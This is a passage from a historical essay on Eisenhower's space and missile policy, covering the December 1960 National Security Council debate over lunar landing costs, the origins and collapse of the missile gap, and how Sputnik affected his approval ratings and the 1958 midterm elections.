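The June 1958 draft had already directed officials to choose some projects that had scientific or military value and would also make a good impression abroad. The 1960 rule was more competitive because it called for a visible advantage over the Soviet Union. Its requirement of scientific or technological value was weak, since officials can nearly always find some in a project they want, and the policy set no minimum.

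The 1960 policy repeated the claim that nothing else could equal the psychological effect of human spaceflight. It called for officials to continue with "manned space flight and exploration" as soon as reasonably practicable, starting with the recovery of a person from orbit. Eisenhower approved the policy on 26 January 1960, but eleven months later he was no longer willing to go beyond that first step.

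### The council meeting of 20 December 1960

NASA's planners had meanwhile gone much further than Mercury. Their first long-range plan, completed in December 1959, made human exploration of the Moon and nearby planets a long-term goal and put the first flight to the Moon "beyond 1970". According to Logsdon, Eisenhower learned of the lunar plans in May 1960, when NASA submitted its budget request for fiscal 1962. Eisenhower asked Kistiakowsky to find out the plans' goals, missions and costs, which led to Hornig's panel. The council heard the panel's findings a month before Eisenhower left office.

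Glennan opened the meeting with a chart of planned missions. Instruments would strike the Moon in 1962 and land gently on it in 1963. In 1965 NASA would test a prototype of the spacecraft that was to follow Mercury, and a person would land on the Moon some time after 1970. Dryden expected the first attempt to put an American in orbit to come in July 1962. He said that Saturn would cost $7 billion over nine years, and that between 1964 and 1966 the government would have to decide whether to pay for landing a person on the Moon.

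Eisenhower said he could understand scientists' curiosity, but not their haste to satisfy it. He saw no practical test of whether a space programme was useful, and wanted one. He would do whatever security required, but wished to avoid "a SPUTNIK complex", the urge "to do everything yesterday". He was not prepared to support the $2.4 billion a year projected for 1970. Two years earlier, he recalled, people had spoken of $1 billion as the upper limit, and NASA was now about to pass it.

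Eisenhower gave prestige some weight. He said he would not hesitate to support large programmes for security, for specific scientific information or for necessary "psychological reasons", but he doubted that these reasons could justify the sums on the chart.

Kistiakowsky then presented the panel's report, warning that Maurice Stans, the budget director, would find it unpleasant to hear. The panel had found that human spaceflight could not then be justified on scientific grounds. Instruments could do most of an astronaut's work sooner, and people on the ground could make the decisions with the help of computers. A much higher risk of failure was also acceptable on flights without crews. The remaining reasons to send people were an emotional urge to explore, like the one that had driven Columbus, and the political value of prestige.

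The meeting is best known for a remark Eisenhower made when Columbus was mentioned. In the popular version, which Logsdon's collection also gives, he said he was not willing to "hock his jewels" to send people to the Moon. According to the National Security Council memorandum, he said that, "like Isabella, we were hocking our jewels for this purpose". Isabella was the Spanish queen who, according to legend, offered her jewels to pay for Columbus's voyage. In the memorandum, Eisenhower is complaining about what the government was already doing, not announcing a refusal. An official wrote this summary the next day, so it may not preserve his exact words, but it is better evidence than the popular version. Glennan's diary records a harsher remark, that Eisenhower "couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the moon". The memorandum gives a milder version, that he did not care whether the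 man landed "soft or hard".

The memorandum's cost figures contain a mistake. It gives $3 billion for Saturn and $25.5 billion to $53 billion for Nova, a much larger rocket that NASA expected to need for a landing. These add up to $28.5 billion to $56 billion, but the memorandum gives the total as $33.5 billion to $46 billion. The panel's report has the correct components.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
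|---|---|---|
| Saturn | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Nova, to 1975 | $25.5 billion | $38 billion |
| Total, 1961–1975 | $33.5 billion | $46 billion |

The totals in the memorandum were therefore right, and whoever wrote it down had garbled one Saturn figure and one Nova figure.

The panel based its estimate on the assumption that a rocket programme's cost is roughly proportional to the weight of the rocket and its payload without fuel. Nova would weigh about six times as much as Saturn, so it should cost about six times as much. NASA's engineers pointed out that they could reuse some of the work on Saturn, and the panel accepted a factor of four as the lowest possible figure. It then assumed that spending on Nova would follow the same pattern as spending on Saturn, seven years later. Multiplying Saturn's $8 billion by four and by six gives $32 billion and $48 billion, but the figures in the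 table are lower because the panel stopped counting in 1975, when it thought the first landing might take place. It admitted that its estimates for Nova's earliest years had "only reasonableness to recommend them".

The estimate was too pessimistic. NASA landed people on the Moon in 1969 for about $25 billion, using a rocket smaller than Nova and having two spacecraft meet in orbit around the Moon. The panel had considered assembling a spacecraft in earth orbit but did not expect any such alternative to change the cost much. It was right, though, that a landing would cost many times more than Mercury's $350 million. It also warned that a lunar landing was "implicit" in flying people on Saturn, because a landing would be the programme's first really big achievement. A president who approved the next spacecraft would therefore be taking a step towards a landing.

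Fred Scribner of the Treasury asked how much of the cost was for bringing the astronaut home. Kistiakowsky replied that a landing without a return trip would cost only $8 billion to $9 billion, but nobody pursued the idea. Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, agreed with the panel that sending a person was unnecessary where instruments could make the observations.

Eisenhower considered several ways to slow the spending. When he suggested an annual ceiling, Dryden objected that spreading the work over more years would not reduce its total cost. Eisenhower agreed, but said the government would at least spend less in any one year. He wondered why a particular flight had to happen in 1963 rather than 1965. He also feared that the first death in space would force the country to start again and spend twice as much. Stans said that only cancelling something as large as Saturn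 would cut the budget much further, but nobody proposed to cancel Saturn.

Kistiakowsky said Soviet propaganda had persuaded people that achievements in space were an accurate measure of a country's science and technology as a whole. As an alternative, he suggested that the government might "re-educate" people at home and abroad to see that there were other measures, so that it could slow the space programme without political harm. Eisenhower thought he could use $1 billion better on some other part of the Cold War, and that another $500 million for information services might do more good than spending the same amount on space. The $500 million was several times the US Information Agency's annual budget, and he did not ask anyone to plan for such an increase.

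There was some evidence for Kistiakowsky's idea. The 1960 policy recorded that most people abroad still thought the United States was probably ahead in science generally, though behind in space, so they could distinguish between the two. But it also warned that many expected the United States to catch up in space and might come to see the country as "second best" if it did not. Bronk, who had made a similar suggestion in October 1957, had regretted the press's lack of interest, and Kistiakowsky did not explain how to overcome it.

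By the end, Eisenhower was ready to say he saw "no scientific or psychological reason" to send people into space after Mercury. He called the idea of a man on the Moon "sheer Buck Rogers fiction", after the hero of a science-fiction comic strip. Glennan had already decided not to begin a full-scale programme beyond Mercury. He believed the urge to put people in space would disappear as the scientific satellites produced solid results.

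The formal decision was more cautious than Eisenhower's remarks. The council agreed that further testing was needed to establish "whether there are any valid scientific reasons" for human flights after Mercury. This did not forbid such flights, and work continued on Saturn, which could carry them. But it required a scientific justification, and the president's advisers had just told him that science could not justify the programme. Eisenhower repeated the decision in his last budget message in January 1961, which asked for about $1.11 billion for NASA.

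Kennedy's advisers had similar doubts. In a memorandum written on the day of the council meeting, Neustadt asked whether the United States, if it was likely to stay behind, should leave the race for "Sputnik-type firsts" and spend the money on something else. Five months later, Kennedy chose to race for the Moon.

### Was it a refusal?

Eisenhower was willing to compete in space, but he refused to let competition decide how much the country would spend. He funded a rocket so that the country need not be ashamed, and he let NASA hurry an astronaut towards orbit for political reasons. Mercury was a limited exception that used an existing rocket and had a cost the government could estimate. Going to the Moon would have been a fifteen-year commitment costing roughly a hundred times as much.

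David Callahan and Fred Greenstein call Eisenhower "The Reluctant Racer" in the title of their essay in *Spaceflight and the Myth of Presidential Leadership* (University of Illinois Press). According to The Space Review, the essay began as a paper for a 1993 symposium. The phrase fits his approval of Mercury and his later complaint about a Sputnik complex. It fits reconnaissance satellites less well, because he pursued them without reluctance and did not treat them as a race for public attention. Logsdon accounts for both better when he says that Eisenhower recognised that the country was in a space race but was not interested in winning it at any cost.

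Shanahan's doctoral thesis, *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (2014), rejects the idea that Eisenhower was reacting to the Soviet Union at all. It argues against older histories in which Sputnik forced a passive president into action. In Shanahan's account, Eisenhower followed a deliberate course that began with the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, continued through the CIA's reconnaissance work and led to the act that created NASA. Nicholas Sambaluk's *The Other Space Race* (2015) belongs to the same reassessment, and a review of it emphasises that Sputnik did not take Eisenhower and his chief advisers by surprise.

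Evidence from before October 1957 supports much of this. Eisenhower had already given the ICBM the highest priority, approved the U-2 and adopted a policy to protect the passage of satellites. He kept all three after Sputnik. Shanahan is also right that a president can be active without making dramatic announcements.

Shanahan goes too far in claiming that Sputnik "had no impact on the policies already in place". The Pentagon refused von Braun a satellite launch for two years, then ordered one five days after Sputnik 2. Killian was still considering a space programme run by the Pentagon at the end of 1957, so a civilian agency was not already settled policy. Nothing in the earlier policy required an American in orbit by the early 1960s. Eisenhower himself acknowledged Sputnik's effect on his government when he told the council in December 1960 that the Sputnik complex "impelled us to do everything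 yesterday".

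## What was the missile gap, and why could Eisenhower not dispel it?

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had or would soon have many more ICBMs than the Americans. In December 1957 US intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 by the middle of 1961, but at that point they had four launchers. Eisenhower doubted the gap, but his agencies kept forecasting a large Soviet force, and his best evidence against the gap came from secret flights that had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

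### How the belief arose

Americans had already worried about a "bomber gap". At an air display in July 1955, US attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* suggests that the Soviets may have flown the same aircraft past more than once. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and guessed generously at how fast the factory could build them. By 1956 the agencies forecast that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

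Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how CIA economists refuted this forecast. The economists studied the tail numbers on photographs of new Bisons. The last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

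Kaplan argues that after the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, analysts kept the figure of 500 but decided that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles. They could instead have concluded that the Soviet Union was not preparing to destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

Many people took Sputnik as proof of a general Soviet lead, though the launch didn't show how many missiles the Soviets were building. U.S. intelligence agencies also moved up their forecasts. According to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), written two months after the launch, the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961 but now expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

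Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". More than a year later it had only four launchers, but CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June.

In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali draws on Soviet records to explain why Khrushchev bluffed. Late in 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers while his engineers developed better missiles. He knew that his country was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. John Prados, another historian on the panel, pointed out that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American officer with access to the US estimates. Khrushchev could tell which of his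 boasts the Americans believed if Whalen's reports reached him.

### The Gaither report

In the spring of 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts whether the country should build fallout shelters. The panel was named after its first chairman, the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither. Its members expanded their study to cover all of nuclear defence and reported on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik 2.

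The panel warned that the danger might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, because Soviet ICBMs could by then destroy most American bombers on the ground. Even without attacking, the Soviet Union could use such a lead to blackmail a country that was unable to strike back, as Kaplan explained at the JFK Library. The panel recommended spending about $44 billion over five years, roughly a year's defence budget. About $19 billion was for measures such as building more missiles and protecting the bombers, and $25 billion was for shelters.

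Eisenhower accepted some of the advice on protecting the bombers but rejected the large shelter programme. He also refused to publish the report because he thought a president should be able to get advice in confidence. In December the *Washington Post* printed an alarming account of it. Critics could now say that the president's own experts agreed with them and that he was hiding their advice.

### Counting what the Soviets could build

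A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) was the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, though agencies that disagreed could add footnotes. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate, said the Soviet effort might be a "crash" programme. It predicted that the Soviets would have ten prototype missiles by mid-1959 at the latest. Counting from the first ten, they could have 100 in about a year and 500 in two or at most three years.

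To go from 10 missiles to 100 in a year, the Soviets would have to add 90, or seven to eight a month. Reaching 500 would take another 400, or about 33 a month if they did it in one year and 17 a month if they took two. They would also have to build missiles for testing and training, and provide a launching site and a trained crew for each operational missile.

None of the thresholds came from evidence about Soviet plans. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) explained that officials had chosen 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily, to gauge how fast the Soviets could build them. When Soviet engineers tested fewer missiles than expected in early 1958, the agencies pushed back their date for the first ten by six months. They pushed back the date for 500 by the same amount, because they had calculated it by adding two or three years to the first date.

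The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the estimate of August 1958, states in a footnote that its figures "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". People tended to overlook this warning and compare the number of missiles the United States planned to build with the number the Soviet Union could build, which made the Americans look further behind than any evidence justified.

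The next table compares the agencies' forecasts for mid-1961. The true count comes from a history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The separate figures for August 1960 are in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
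| December 1957 | Could have 500 by then, or by mid-1962 at the latest | | |
| August 1958 | Could have 500 during 1961, or in 1962 at the latest | | |
| December 1958 | Could have 500, but more probably in 1962 | | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers | 185 | Towards 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Agreed with main estimate |
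| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | |

The services did not formally disagree over the numbers until February 1960, and their forecasts differed more for later years than for earlier ones. In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 700 launchers by mid-1963, while the CIA expected 400 and the Army and Navy expected 200. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

### How one or two factories became 200 missiles

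In February 1960 the agencies for the first time forecast a probable Soviet force instead of a possible one. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* shows that they had already concluded the Soviet programme was not a crash effort, mainly because Soviet engineers were testing missiles more slowly than expected.

The analysts began with the R-7, which had flown well in tests, and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. They also calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would want for attacking American bomber bases and other nuclear forces. Finally, they considered how many missiles Soviet factories could deliver. Parkinson and Potter report that the analysts based the low forecast on the output of one plant and the high forecast on two. The monthly rates below are derived from the published totals.

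| | Low forecast: one plant | High forecast: two plants |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles held, mid-1960 | 50 | 50 |
| Added over the next year | 125 | 220 |
| Average per month | About 10 | About 18 |
| Missiles held, mid-1961 | 175 | 270 |
| On launchers, mid-1961 | 140 | 200 |

The analysts had no direct evidence of the rate of production, as they admitted that August. Their arithmetic was still reasonable, because a large industrial country could certainly build ten missiles a month, and they allowed for some missiles not being on launchers. By assuming a second plant, they added 60 missiles on launchers to the forecast.

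They wrongly assumed that the Soviet leaders had decided to build such a force. The R-7 was hard to use as a weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate launching facilities and, like the Atlas, used liquid oxygen. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. American analysts could not observe that decision, and they took the continuing tests as a sign that deployment would follow. But the Soviets had good reason to keep flying the R-7 anyway, because they also needed it for space launches.

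Analysts had wondered why they could not find any missile bases. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launching sites and could confirm only the known test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, a CIA specialist on Soviet missiles, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. It seemed unlikely that so many people could work unnoticed, even in a country as secretive as the Soviet Union.

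The CIA lowered its forecasts only gradually. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), its estimators believed they could not rule out deployment just because they lacked firm evidence of it. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that evidence on the number of missiles was fragmentary. "We would prefer to pass over it completely," he wrote, but he thought the ICBM was so dangerous that the agencies had to offer a figure.

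### The dissents

The Air Force's chief of intelligence thought that the Soviet Union wanted enough military superiority to dictate to the United States or destroy it. On that view, the Soviets would build missiles as fast as they could, and any that did not appear in photographs must be in places that nobody had photographed. Kaplan describes intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command who went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries.

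The Army's chief of intelligence argued in the opposite direction in the August 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He saw no evidence that the Soviets had built more ICBMs than they needed for research and development. He counted the repeated failure to find bases as evidence and warned that ignoring it would lead to "unrealistic over-estimation". This was the best reasoning in the estimate, although his forecast of 50 launchers was still far too high.

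Each service had an interest in its own estimate of the Soviet missile force. A large force would justify more Air Force bombers and missiles, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. Kaplan says few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly for this reason. Suspecting the Army's motives was a poor way to judge its argument, which officials could have checked against the evidence. Self-interest also cannot explain the CIA's overestimate, since the agency had no bombers or missiles to buy.

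### Alsop, Symington and Kennedy

Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist with excellent contacts in Washington, brought the missile gap to wide public attention. In August 1958 he accused the administration of misleading the country and forecast 1,000 Soviet ICBMs against 70 American ones in 1961, and 2,000 against 130 in 1963. His Soviet figure for 1961 was twice what the agencies thought the Soviet Union was capable of.

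Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri who hoped to become president, had been secretary of the Air Force under Harry Truman. His chief informant on Soviet missiles was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide and wartime pilot. Lanphier now worked for Convair, which built the Atlas missile and so stood to gain if the government bought more missiles.

In August 1958 Symington brought Lanphier to see Allen Dulles. Lanphier insisted that the Soviets had tested far more than the six ICBMs the CIA had counted. He argued that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was reliable, so a country that had tested only six could not have 100 missiles ready in 1959 or 1960, as the official estimates allowed. An Air Force colonel investigated for Dulles and found no missed tests. The colonel suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range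 missiles.

Lanphier had found a serious flaw in the estimates, but he blamed the count of six, which was correct, when the error was in the forecast of 100.

At the end of the month Symington wrote to Eisenhower with his complaint. The president replied that Symington's sources in the Air Force could not know everything that senior intelligence officials knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests.

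John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and again in his presidential campaign. The JFK Library quotes him blaming the country's position on "complacent miscalculations, penny-pinching budget cutbacks" and rivalry between the armed services. The charge suited his larger theme that the United States had stagnated under Eisenhower.

Kennedy also made a more careful argument in February 1960, when he told the Senate that he wanted to avoid disputes over dates and numbers. He said that the country could not be sure of its security, and that if it had to make a mistake, "I want us to err on the side of security". This was a serious reply to anyone who only doubted the estimates, because building too few missiles might lose a war, while building too many would mostly waste money. But the argument could justify almost any number of missiles as long as nobody could prove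 how many the Soviets had.

The most sophisticated critics worked at RAND. In January 1959 its analyst Albert Wohlstetter published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued for judging American strength by how many weapons would survive a Soviet attack rather than by comparing the two countries' totals. Eisenhower's advisers reasoned similarly when they favoured submarines and underground silos. But Wohlstetter's urgency depended on how many missiles the Soviets had, and RAND was getting its figures from the Air Force. Kaplan writes that RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs and thought this cautious, but some agencies would soon be forecasting 50.

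### The administration's answers

The administration weakened its case by changing its figures. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, said the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no gap. Gates explained that the intelligence agencies were now estimating how many missiles the Soviets intended to build, rather than how many they could build.

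This was a better way to make an estimate, but it sounded like a trick. On 29 January Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called Dulles before two committees to ask about the Soviet threat and why the administration had changed "the yardstick for measuring this threat". Dulles answered that the new figures reflected both new evidence and a new method, and that the Soviets were testing missiles at an orderly pace. The committees' lawyer questioned him until late in the afternoon, but the senators remained sceptical.

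Senators had some reason to be suspicious. Analysts can try to measure capacity from things such as factory space, but to estimate intentions they must judge what foreign leaders want. The senators suspected that an administration determined to balance the budget had chosen the more comforting method. Dulles also had to admit that the Air Force disagreed with him.

Eisenhower also had a reason for doubt that he could not easily explain in public. When the charges began to spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and found that analysts had assumed a second Bison factory and high rates of production, neither of which was real. Eisenhower saw that the missile forecasts might have the same faults. He was right, but the mistake about bombers could not prove that there were no missiles.

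### Why Eisenhower could not publish his evidence

Only a few members of Congress knew that the U-2 existed. The Soviets knew about the flights but had kept their protests private. If Eisenhower had announced that he was photographing their country, Khrushchev would have had to respond in public, and the flights would probably have had to stop. Publishing what the Turkish radar had found would have shown the Soviets which tests the Americans could detect. Even in a closed hearing, Dulles was reluctant to discuss failed Soviet tests because the sources were sensitive.

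The evidence was also incomplete, because U-2 pilots had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union. To prove that the Soviets did not have dozens of missile bases, analysts needed photographs of every place where a base might be. The pilots had not photographed Plesetsk, in the far north, where analysts suspected a base. Plesetsk was among Powers's targets when the Soviets shot him down.

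After the crash exposed the U-2, Eisenhower could have said more about what it had found, but this would not have settled the argument. Air Force officers had seen the same photographs and still believed that hundreds of missiles were on the way. Publishing the official estimates would have made matters worse for him by revealing that the agencies expected at least 140 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the American schedule of late 1957 had provided for only 65 by that year.

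At the JFK Library, Naftali described Eisenhower's political difficulty. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin and behaving like the leader of the stronger country. Without firm intelligence, Eisenhower could not safely tell the public that Khrushchev was bluffing, because being wrong would have left the country exposed to attack.

CORONA provided the wide coverage Eisenhower needed, but too late to help him. The film from August 1960 contained no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. The first satellite photographs of an ICBM site came in December, a month after the presidential election.

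### What Kennedy knew before the election

Day shows in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy saw the secret intelligence before he became president, although some accounts excuse his use of the missile gap by saying he did not. Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on 23 July 1960 and gave Johnson, his running mate, a similar briefing five days later. Dulles wrote to Eisenhower that he had covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers as well as Berlin, Cuba and the Congo.

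The letter does not include the numbers Dulles used. Day writes that the CIA believed the Soviets had no more than a dozen ICBMs, and the agencies did put the number at only about ten at the start of 1960. But the missile gap was mainly a forecast. The estimate in force on 23 July put the Soviet total at 140 to 200 by the following summer, and the one that replaced it nine days later contained the CIA's figure of 150. If Dulles described these estimates accurately, he gave Kennedy good reason to expect a gap.

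Kennedy also asked how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department, so Kennedy heard only the Soviet side of the comparison from him. Kennedy said he hoped to see Gates.

Day suggests that historians compare Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefing to see whether he toned down his claims. Kennedy still raised the subject in October, when he told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the Soviets were rapidly building a missile force that endangered the country's ability to retaliate. More cautious wording after the briefing would prove little, because he had already avoided exact numbers in his Senate speech in February, five months before he met Dulles.

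The briefing therefore disproves the claim that Kennedy knew nothing, but it does not show that he lied. He could fairly have told voters that the experts disagreed and that the gap lay in the future, but he usually spoke of it with more confidence.

### The farewell address

Eisenhower answered the charge again in his last message to Congress, on 12 January 1961, saying that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same". Five days later, in his televised farewell address, he turned from the false forecasts to the people who benefited from them.

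Eisenhower pointed out that the United States had no permanent arms industry before the Second World War. It now had one and a very large military establishment, and he accepted that it needed both. But he warned against "the acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". He also feared that a scientific and technological elite might capture public policy, and he spoke of the temptation to see some spectacular and costly action as the answer to every difficulty.

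The missile gap had given Eisenhower good examples of this influence. Lanphier had carried Air Force rumours to a senator while working for the company that made the Atlas missile, and generals had supported forecasts that would enlarge their own forces. The words "sought or unsought" were important because the influence could grow without a conspiracy. An Air Force officer could sincerely believe in a huge Soviet force and also want the weapons to meet it.

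But the arms industry was only partly responsible for the missile gap. CIA analysts, who had no financial interest in selling missiles, had made the same basic mistake, and Khrushchev had worked hard to deceive them. Eisenhower's warning helps explain why the false forecasts found such powerful supporters, but it explains less well why so many honest people believed them.

### The end of the gap in 1961

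On 6 February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no missile gap. He had been in office for less than three weeks and thought they would not quote him. Newspapers reported his remark the next day. The White House denied that it had reached that conclusion, and Kennedy told a press conference that the study was not finished.

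McNamara was right, but the government could not yet prove it. Eight days later Kent still wrote that the agencies did not know how many ICBMs the Soviets had. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded later in his presidency, McNamara blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

The proof came from two sources that spring and summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. His testimony alone was not enough, and in June the agencies still thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. Then satellites took much better pictures. Analysts identified bases at Plesetsk and Yurya in northern Russia and learned what a Soviet ICBM base looked like from above, so they could rule out many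 of the other suspected sites.

The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains an estimate dated 21 September, in which the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" and put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, with little growth expected in the next few months. They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. Only the Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

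The Soviet Union had built a large missile force against America's allies but only a token one against the United States. The agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at western Europe.

Four days after the estimate, Alsop reported its main finding in his column. He wrote that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50.

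## What did the refusal cost at home?

Eisenhower lost very little popularity over Sputnik. His approval rating had already fallen 14 points in 1957 before the launch, and it fell only two more in the following weeks. His party lost badly in 1958, mainly for other reasons, and lost in 1960 so narrowly that many things could have decided the result. He kept most of his control over the budget, but his policy did not last. Within about four months of Eisenhower leaving office, Kennedy had asked for more missiles and proposed sending people to the Moon.

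### Approval

The polling company Gallup regularly asked Americans whether they approved of the way Eisenhower was handling his job. The figures below come from Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings*.

| Poll | Approve | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 17–22 January 1957 | 73% | Second term begins |
| 19–24 September 1957 | 59% | Little Rock crisis; last poll before Sputnik |
| 10–15 October 1957 | 57% | Sputnik 1 |
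| 7–12 November 1957 | 58% | Sputnik 2 |
| 2–7 January 1958 | 60% | Vanguard explosion, Gaither leak |
| 27 March–1 April 1958 | 48% | Recession; three US satellites in orbit |
| 15–20 October 1958 | 57% | Midterm campaign |
| 16–21 October 1959 | 67% | Soviet probes reach the Moon |
| 26–31 May 1960 | 65% | Loss of the U-2, failed Paris summit |
| 18–23 October 1960 | 58% | Presidential campaign |

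Gallup never found Eisenhower's approval below 57 per cent in 1957, and most of the decline came before Sputnik's launch. Some accounts make the fall look much steeper. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, for example, says his approval dropped from almost 80 per cent in late 1956 to 50 per cent in late 1957.

Even the two points he lost in October may have had nothing to do with space. That September the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, had defied a federal court order to let black students into a white high school in Little Rock. On 24 September, the last day of Gallup's September poll, Eisenhower sent paratroopers to enforce the order, so the October poll was the first to register the reaction to both the troops and Sputnik. Two points is also a small change for such a poll. In July 1960 Gallup put Eisenhower at 49 per cent, and two weeks later at 63.

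Eisenhower's approval rating fell most sharply in early 1958, dropping 12 points in less than three months. The recession is a much more likely explanation than the space race, because the United States was doing better in space by then, with Explorer 1, Vanguard 1 and Explorer 3 all in orbit by the end of March.

### How worried were Americans?

The press and Congress were alarmed. *Newsweek* threw away 1.3 million printed covers about new cars to put Sputnik on the front. *Life* ran an article called "The Case for Being Panicky". In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson told Democratic senators that the winners of the race for space would have "total control over the earth". NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes the whole country's mood as hysteria.

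Opinion polls suggest that most Americans did not think Sputnik had left their country dangerously behind. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls a year after the launch, at a seminar recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one national survey, 13 per cent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. When Gallup questioned people in Washington and Chicago, only half considered Sputnik a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance.

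Some of this calm came from ignorance. Only about 17 per cent of people in Baltimore had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many newspaper articles after the launch hardly changed that. In a Minnesota poll, 65 per cent thought the United States could launch one within 30 days. Michael concluded that any trauma had "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Politicians had judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage, and their alarmed statements then gave the newspapers more to print.

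Claude Robinson's survey, which Wagner reports in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, found that 95 per cent of Americans had heard of Sputnik but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. Only 39 per cent thought Eisenhower had failed to provide the necessary leadership. Many more blamed poor science education or national complacency for the American lag in missiles.

Americans worried more about Soviet missiles than about the satellite. According to American Heritage, Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range rockets. By early 1958, more than a third believed Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* uses letters to the media to show how misunderstandings about satellites and missiles fed these worries. Letter-writers were probably more anxious than most people, so the letters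 are better evidence of what Americans feared than of how many were afraid. The public did not panic, but many voters believed in a Soviet missile strength that Eisenhower had good reason to doubt.

### The midterm elections of 1958

In November 1958 the Republicans lost 48 seats in the House of Representatives, 13 in the Senate and seven governorships (Busch, *1958-1962 Midterms Pave Way for Great Society*, 2006). The president's party nearly always loses seats at a midterm, but this defeat was unusually heavy. In 1954 the Republicans had lost only 18 House seats (Brookings, *Losses by the President's Party in Midterm Elections, 1862*, 2019).

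Tufte (1975), in *Determinants of the Outcomes of Midterm Congressional Elections*, offers a way to estimate how much of the Republican loss in 1958 space could explain. He compared each party's vote with its average share in the previous eight House elections. By that measure, a normal Republican vote was 49.8 per cent. The party won 43.9 per cent, 5.9 points short.

Tufte then fitted a formula to eight midterms between 1938 and 1970, using the president's approval rating and the past year's change in real income per person, in dollars:

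Difference from normal vote = −11.08 + (0.133 × approval) + (0.035 × change in income)

In 1958 Eisenhower's approval was 56 per cent on Tufte's figures, and real income had fallen by $13. The formula therefore predicts a Republican vote of 45.7 per cent, about 4.1 points below normal. It does not explain the other 1.8 points of the shortfall.

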